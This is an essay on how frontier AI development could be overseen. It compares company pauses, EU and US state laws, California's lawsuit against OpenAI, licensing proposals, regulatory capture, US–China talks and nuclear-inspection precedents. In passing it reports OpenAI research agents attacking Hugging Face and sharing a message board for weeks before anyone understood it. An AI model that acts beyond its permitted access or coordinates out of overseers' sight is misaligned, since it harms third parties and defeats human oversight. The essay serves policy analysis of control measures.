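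OpenAI gave up more when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had planned to sell the model within weeks. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. If so, safety staff can get a planned release delayed. But OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so the case doesn't show whether the company would accept a delay that left it with nothing competitive to sell.

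It is less clear who in the company makes these decisions. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review judgements about whether a model's protections are sufficient, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI did not say in its August announcement who had ordered the pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish four things about any power to stop: a named decision-maker, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has exercised or tested under independent observation. For its September pause, OpenAI gave the date and length but did not name a decision-maker or report any independent observation.

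Anthropic's delay differs from OpenAI's pauses because no incident prompted it. Amodei said the company moved pre-training from November to January to hold itself to a higher standard. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. Dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others will join them. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest competitor, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

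Together, the pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop large training runs and will sometimes do so even when it means a real sacrifice, but they are weak evidence about how it will behave next time. Outsiders hear about the pauses that companies announce, but not about the proposed pauses that managers refused. A company that paused in five cases out of five would have shown much more restraint than one that paused in five out of 50, but outsiders would see the same five announcements.

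The longest of these stops also lasted only weeks, and the companies say competition makes longer ones difficult. OpenAI cites the cost of its September pause as a reason for common standards, because it could not know whether other companies were taking similar precautions. The commentator Zvi is more sceptical, arguing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its competitors into a race to build superintelligence while trying to set them a good example, and that the example is still "woefully inadequate".

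### What public authorities can do

A public authority can bind a company that would rather continue, provided a law gives it the power.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Maximum financial penalty | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
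| California's SB 53 | The attorney general, through the courts | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The attorney general, through the courts | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None |
| White House Accord | Nobody | None | None |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, ask for access to the source code, and evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk or take the model off the European market. It can fine a provider that refuses, gives it false information or breaks the AI Act's other rules for these models.

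All four links are present here, but they cover only part of a model's life cycle. The Commission controls access to the European market, so it can threaten a company's European sales. It has little power over an internal research model that nobody sells, such as the one responsible for most of the July attack. It also can't send staff to stop a training run in California.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. If a company promises in its framework to stop training at a certain threshold, breaking that promise violates the law. But the company chooses what to promise, and it can weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that expects to reach a threshold therefore has an incentive to rewrite the framework first.

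The White House Accord has no enforcement mechanism, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A public promise can still help, since journalists and investors can compare it with what the company does. Amodei welcomed the Accord but warned that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

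### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it pays. A fine therefore deters the company only if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that it will have to pay, F is the fine and G is the gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose a developer with a turnover of $40 billion promises in its framework to monitor its research agents. It spends $1.5 billion a year running them. If monitoring adds 20% to that cost, as OpenAI estimates for its own system, the developer can save $300 million a year by not monitoring them.

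| | $1 million penalty | 3% of turnover ($1.2 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at a 10% chance of paying | $100,000 | $120 million |
| Expected cost at a 50% chance of paying | $500,000 | $600 million |
| Chance of paying needed to deter | None is high enough | More than 25% |

The $1 million penalty wouldn't deter the developer even if it were certain to pay, because it would still be $299 million better off. A company of this size takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. The penalty applies to each violation, but California would have to prove 1,200 violations, each drawing the maximum penalty, to match a fine of 3%. New York, where penalties are higher, would still have to prove about 400.

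Even the larger fine would not deter the company if the chance of paying it is only 10%. Auditors, incident reports and whistleblowers therefore help to deter violations, as well as showing what companies are doing. If they raised the chance from 10% to 30%, the expected cost would rise from $120 million to $360 million, and breaking the promise would no longer be profitable. The 3% is also a maximum, and the Commission must consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted. If the company expected a fine of 1%, or $400 million, the chance of paying would have to exceed 75% to deter it.

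This calculation leaves out other effects of a penalty, which can damage a company's reputation, encourage customers to sue and make it harder to recruit staff. Losing a market may also cost far more than a fine. If the developer made a fifth of its sales in the EU, a year's exclusion would cost it $8 billion in turnover, almost seven times the maximum fine.

Fines may also deter less than their size suggests. Managers who gain from an early release may have left by the time the company pays. A company may also not realise it is taking a risk. OpenAI did not intend the attack on Hugging Face and gained nothing from it, so the threat of a fine could have helped only by making the company more careful beforehand. If a model caused a disaster costing more than the company was worth, no court could recover the full amount.

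### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under older, more general law. He did not rely on SB 53's penalties for unreported incidents because the state accepts that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, according to Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

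Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. He argues that this created a public nuisance, the legal term for an unreasonable interference with public safety or other common rights. He also alleges unfair and fraudulent business practices, saying that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. According to the complaint, the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company chose to test such models in a flawed environment.

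California's attorney general wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out. It says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and introduced a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. It also says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to.

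Bonta disputes this. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office served an investigative subpoena in September and says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. The complaint alleges that the company replied to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A court could order OpenAI to produce more, so the case may reveal much about the incidents whatever the verdict.

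A court order would be much stronger than SB 53's penalties. A judge could require OpenAI to monitor every test or isolate certain work from the internet, and could punish the company for disobeying. The deception claim could also make voluntary promises enforceable, because a company that advertises safeguards it doesn't have may be misleading its customers. Companies might respond by keeping their promises or making them vaguer.

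The law lacks a trigger stated in advance. Nobody told OpenAI before July exactly what precautions would keep a dangerous test from being a public nuisance, and a court will have to work this out afterwards. This lets the law cover new dangers but makes it slow to prevent them. Taking back profits alone would also be a weak deterrent. If F equals G in the formula above, a company with any chance of escaping detection can still expect to gain by breaking the rule, so the court or another law would have to add a further penalty.

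### Licensing before training or release

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a covered model. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei compares this to aviation, where aircraft must pass technical inspections before they can be sold. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the US government the power to prevent or discourage the release of any model with a significant chance of causing a catastrophe.

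By the end of November, Amodei wanted these powers to cover training and internal use as well. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises his plan, under which developers would have to assess risks before training a frontier model. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and the government could block a training run or release that posed an unacceptable risk, following a defined administrative process. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they had met every requirement.

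The plan also includes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to help build its successors. Suppose a company produces a new generation every 91 days, or four a year, and each one depends on the last. A 60-day wait would reduce this to about 2.4 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would reduce it to about two. Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days, which would still allow about 3.5. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could use older models in the meantime. But even 14 days would give outside evaluators time for the kind of tests that METR usually completes in one to two weeks.

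The best argument for licensing is that some mistakes can't be undone. A developer can't recall published or stolen weights, and agents can attack other companies before anyone has released the model that runs them. A fine comes too late in these cases. Licensing makes the company justify going ahead, so the authority doesn't have to wait for harm or prove that the company broke a rule. It also applies to all competitors within a country, so being careful puts a company at much less of a disadvantage. And an agency with standing powers can respond to a new danger without waiting for the legislature, which matters because AI is advancing quickly. Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

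Opponents can respond that aircraft inspectors know what a safe wing looks like, but there is no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe. A regulator would have to approve or refuse models on weak evidence. Refusing a model could keep useful medicine or security software from people who need it, while approving one could give the public false confidence. Deciding whether to grant a licence before training is even harder, because the model doesn't exist yet.

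Licensing could also entrench the companies that ask for it. Hot Air argues that Amodei wants rules that would slow his competitors and give influence to a network of safety organisations closely tied to Anthropic. The article is partisan and treats Anthropic's interest as proof of its motives, but the general danger is real, since established companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than new ones. A government could abuse its licensing power by refusing a licence to a company whose owners criticised it. Anthropic itself warns against overly broad regulatory power.

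Some of these objections concern the design. Anthropic's June proposal would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and meet a financial test, so it would exempt most new companies. A company refused a licence could appeal to a court, and testers could be paid from a common fund instead of by the developer they examine. The lack of a reliable safety test is a deeper problem, and a reason to base a training licence on what an inspector can check, such as whether the sandbox holds, whether monitors cover the run and whether the command to stop the run works.

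Whether a licence requirement binds developers can depend on what happens when the regulator misses a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses a plan for mandatory testing by CAISI before release. Under this plan, CAISI couldn't block a model, and developers could release it if the agency didn't finish testing in time. If CAISI could test 20 models a year and companies submitted 30, ten could be released untested. Making developers wait until testing was finished would keep those ten off the market, but delays at the agency would then hold up models that might be harmless.

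Other critics think Amodei's proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Under a ban, officials would not have to judge each safety case, but they would still have to decide which models are too powerful. A developer might not know that its model was too powerful until after training.

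A middle course would require approval for releases and the largest training runs, and give an independent supervisor the power to halt a short list of dangerous activities. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest three such activities: starting a run above a set amount of compute, releasing a model above a set capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox. They would start with a contract between companies and an independent body, and later put it into law. They point out that no leading developer has yet described anyone outside the company with the power to stop any of its activities.

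The supervisor would also need milder powers. Bank supervisors can question a bank, then warn it, then give it an order, and they use the milder steps far more often than the severe ones. A warning works because the bank knows a harsher step may follow. Even so, Switzerland's financial regulator used many of its broad powers over Credit Suisse, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. An AI supervisor could rehearse a stop order on a small training run, so that both sides know before an emergency who gives the order, who carries it out and how long it takes.

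## Who would oversee: state capacity, rivalry and the costs of surveillance

A public supervisor needs staff who understand the models and a legal right to examine them before it can give a sensible stop order. No government body yet has enough of both. Britain's AISI has many technical experts but no power to demand access to a model, while the EU's AI Office has that power but fewer experts.

### The public bodies

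AISI, part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reported in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. That is a lot for a government testing team but small compared with the industry it studies. Renting 32,000 H100s for a 90-day training run would cost about $138 million at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, well over AISI's annual budget.

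The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that has no regulatory powers. Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor to spend up to $10 million in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that year to give it access to major new models before and after release, but no law required them to.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which funds it largely through existing programmes. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also handle research funding, industrial policy and the rest of the AI Act. If 40 of them supervised ten frontier developers, there would be four people per developer, fewer than the six METR employees now working inside Anthropic. The Commission can, however, require a developer to give it access to a model.

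AISI and CAISI rely on developers to give them access voluntarily. Politico reported in April 2024 that several companies had not given AISI access to models before release, five months after backing such testing at a summit in Britain. Access has improved greatly since then, and AISI has published results that were uncomfortable for the companies concerned. But a developer can still offer a shorter test or an older checkpoint next time, and AISI can't appeal that decision to anyone.

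American policy still relies on developers' consent. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. A model that was dangerous only because it could help make biological weapons, or because it deceived its users, might therefore not qualify. The order doesn't mention CAISI, and it rules out using the scheme to create mandatory licensing. The government also gets access only shortly before release, when the developer may already have been using the model internally for months.

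On 4 October, Trump announced a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI.) Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the Force will review how agencies learn of AI breaches and other failures. It also has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play in overseeing AI.

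The Force coordinates agencies and has no announced powers of its own over developers. It has set some dates for the voluntary White House Accord. After a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

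### Capture, and the case of the 737 MAX

An agency with more staff and stronger powers could still end up serving the industry it supervises, a problem called regulatory capture. This can happen without bribery if officials rely on companies for technical knowledge, expect to work for them later, or gradually come to see problems as the companies do.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, because the manufacturer knows the aircraft best and the FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself. At Boeing, an FAA office of about 45 people supervised about 1,500 of these employees.

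Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in development, and key FAA officials didn't know how much it had changed. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In 2020, the House transportation committee reported that the FAA had delegated too much of its approval work to Boeing. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did this work reported undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA had estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, but it didn't ground the aircraft until after the second crash.

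Much of this carries over to AI. Developers know their models far better than any official does, and a model can change after someone has assessed it, as MCAS did. A developer's employee who signs a safety case may face the same pressure as Boeing's staff did. Congress responded to the pressure at Boeing in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf and by prohibiting manufacturers from interfering with their work. AI law could copy both measures.

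The FAA also had advantages that AI supervisors lack. It had decades of technical standards, and Boeing couldn't sell an aircraft without FAA certification. A crash is impossible to hide, whereas OpenAI's agents shared a message board for weeks before anyone understood what it meant.

Clayton has used aviation as a model for his work. In Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he says that the government "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time". But critics had long complained that the two aims conflicted, and after a fatal crash in 1996 Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the FAA's main duties. Trump gave the Super Intelligence Force a similar double task, to keep America in the lead and to protect Americans' interests.

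The chip industry is already close to the officials who regulate it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, advises Trump on AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by Huang. It also cites a New York Times account of a smuggling investigation into Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer. Commerce Department agents had worked on the case for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and in November it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. None of this proves regulatory capture, but it matters for AI oversight because CAISI is also part of the Commerce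 Department.

### Washington and the states

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so the binding American rules come from the states. The Trump administration has tried to weaken them without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

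Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replies that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He is right that an executive order can't repeal a state statute, but the Justice Department can still sue. A new task force has coordinated the department's civil AI cases since November, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

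Political pressure may matter more than lawsuits. In February, the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier AI bill sponsored by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill would have required published safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers. It passed a House committee with no votes against it but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary and plans to reintroduce the bill.

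Congress could settle the matter, but its members disagree about how. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A House draft in June 2026 proposed a three-year ban, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing it. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who wrote the draft, introduced a narrower bill in July, the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

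Trahan now wants the federal rules to be a floor, so that stricter state laws would survive. If Congress required incident reports within five days, that deadline would replace California's 15-day one, but New York's 72-hour deadline would remain. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which improves the chances of a floor. But they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Unless Trump or enough Republicans accept the bill, the states' laws and the administration's attacks on them are likely to continue.

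The industry argues for one national standard. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, says that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses. That complaint is reasonable for laws on chatbots or age checks but weak against frontier laws, which exempt small businesses and are nearly the same in California and New York. His association also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on the association's assumptions about faster adoption of AI.

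### The argument from rivalry

Opponents of strict oversight often say that America can't afford it while China is competing. The argument runs as follows:

1. Oversight slows down whoever accepts it.
2. Rivals will not accept it.
3. A country that accepts it alone therefore loses its lead, and the world is no safer.

Clayton made a version of this argument when he took charge of the Force. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," because being second increases the dangers from adversaries and being first would help America deal with them.

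The first premise is true, but the size of the delay matters. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes 20% extra computing. A developer with a fixed number of chips that monitored everything would therefore have 1/1.2, or 83%, of its computing left for the work itself. Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and at that rate the developer would make up the difference in ln 1.2 / ln 4.5 ≈ 0.12 years, or about six weeks. The delay wouldn't grow each year, and it would shorten a six-month lead by about a quarter if Chinese developers did no monitoring.

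A long pause or a slow licensing office would reduce the lead much more. But some oversight protects it. A developer that secures its weights and monitors its network makes it harder for a rival to steal in a few days what took years to build. Accidents also delay development, as when OpenAI had to stop training twice in two months.

The second premise is false within a country, because a law can bind every company there, so proposals to pace AI development usually start with companies. An open letter on pacing appeared in July 2026, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has since proposed coordination among companies and between governments. Coordinating without government involvement is legally risky for companies because antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Developers might therefore need the government's permission to slow down together.

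Amodei has also long supported export controls on chips, since a bigger lead over China would give American companies more time for safety. This partly answers the rivalry argument, but the controls make an agreement with China harder. On 16 November, the US restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. China objected three days before the two presidents were due to discuss AI safety.

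The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise that the danger comes mainly from the rival. Suppose that American and Chinese developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by accident. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If oversight halves the American risk, the total falls to 14.5%. The slowdown would have to raise the Chinese risk from 10% to about 14.7% to cancel the benefit. It might do so if Chinese companies saw a chance to win and cut corners, but anyone making the rivalry argument has to show that the increase would be that large.

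These figures cover only accidents. If one country could use a lead in AI to dominate the other, a safer American programme that finished second might still be a disaster for Americans. This is the strongest part of the argument, and it supports careful limits on how much delay to accept. But it does not justify leaving American agents unmonitored, and the victim of the July attack was an American company.

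### What the United States and China have agreed

China's conduct gives some evidence about the second premise. Chinese regulators already require companies to register many public AI services and assess their security, though these checks have mostly concerned the content a service may produce. Neither China nor the United States has agreed to let anyone inspect its training runs.

The two governments have made more modest progress. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start official talks on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. In September, they added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he also expected the countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*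 (2026).

Trump and Xi last met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. In the more general Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. The same day, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

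A warning channel can be useful even between governments that distrust each other. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital, a quick call could stop Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack. But Washington can warn Beijing only about incidents it knows of. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which are serious enough to share. The United States has no such national system, and the attack on Hugging Face fell below even California's reporting threshold.

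So the second premise is too strong as a prediction. China will discuss accidents and military control, where both countries face risks. But nothing so far suggests that either country would accept limits on training that the other could verify.

### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Supporters of an AI treaty often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors measure, seal and film it. They aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, within a month. So governments do sometimes let foreign inspectors into their most sensitive buildings.

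After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared sites. Inspectors who checked only declared data centres could miss undeclared ones in the same way. After Iraq, the agency negotiated a protocol that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea's declaration didn't match their measurements, but the country later expelled them, left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had no effective way to act on what the inspectors had found.

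AI differs from nuclear material in several ways that make it harder to oversee. The compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, while a bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did decades ago, so inspectors would have to look for smaller training runs every year. Stolen model weights, unlike stolen plutonium, can be copied without limit. Chips also have many ordinary uses, and the methods for checking what they compute are far less mature than those for measuring uranium.

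The politics differ as well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states, including the United States and China, to keep nuclear weapons, and they don't have to open their weapons programmes to the IAEA. An AI treaty would need inspections of exactly the countries that the nuclear system exempts.

Arms control between Washington and Moscow is a closer precedent, because those rivals did inspect each other. The New START treaty allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspectors mainly had to count missiles, bombers and warheads, and they could draw on decades of earlier agreements. Even so, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. American and Chinese negotiators would start with less experience, and AI development would be harder to inspect than nuclear weapons.

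### When oversight is the danger

Some critics would object to inspection even if it worked perfectly. A state that can see and stop any large computation has a great deal of power, which it could use against journalists, opponents or business rivals.

The surveillance need not reach most people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends excluding small-scale computing and chips not used for AI from any controls. A researcher who rents eight H100s for a month would not appear on a register that starts at 1,000 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, her chips would perform about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP in that month, about 1/12,000 of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

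This safeguard works only while the threshold stays high. If an authority lowered it threefold every year to keep track of one dangerous ability, it would reach her month's work in about eight and a half years. The law should therefore require officials to return to the legislature before lowering the threshold below a set level. At some point, society may have to accept that an ability has spread and spend on defences instead. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should prefer such resilience from the start, because attempts to restrict AI concentrate power and create single points of failure. The case for resilience is stronger for dangers that defenders can repair, such as software flaws, than for a new biological weapon.

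Large companies can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. Paperwork and audits that cost $10 million a year would take 0.025% of the revenue of a developer with $40 billion in sales, but 10% of the revenue of one with $100 million. High compute thresholds exempt most small companies, and a common fund for audits would help a new company that exceeds them. These measures work well for start-ups that build on other firms' models. They help a new frontier developer less, because it has to meet the full standard when its model may be as dangerous as anyone else's.

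Supervisors also collect secrets that attackers want. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen records of background checks on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. An agency that stored several developers' weights would be a far more valuable target, so its inspectors, like embedded evaluators, should work on the developers' premises. The June executive order allows for limits on how the government may use what it sees, and for protection against insiders. With such rules, official visits need not add much to the risk of theft, though a spy could recruit any additional person given access.

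The hardest objection to answer is that government oversight concentrates power. Power is also concentrated without oversight, because a handful of executives then decide who may use the strongest models. But a government that can license models, read their test results and influence who gets early access could favour its friends. Under the June order, the NSA director sets the threshold using a classified test, and officials help developers choose the "trusted partners" who receive a model first, but outsiders can't check whether either choice is fair.

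The usual safeguards divide these powers. One body can test models while another decides on licences, a court can hear appeals, and legislators from both parties can see the classified evidence. The law can also expire unless the legislature renews it. A company with good lawyers could probably overturn a plainly political refusal under such a system. A quiet approval would be much harder to challenge, because the company that benefits won't complain and the people at risk may never learn of it. Publishing the reasons for approvals as well as refusals would help, as long as officials don't classify them.
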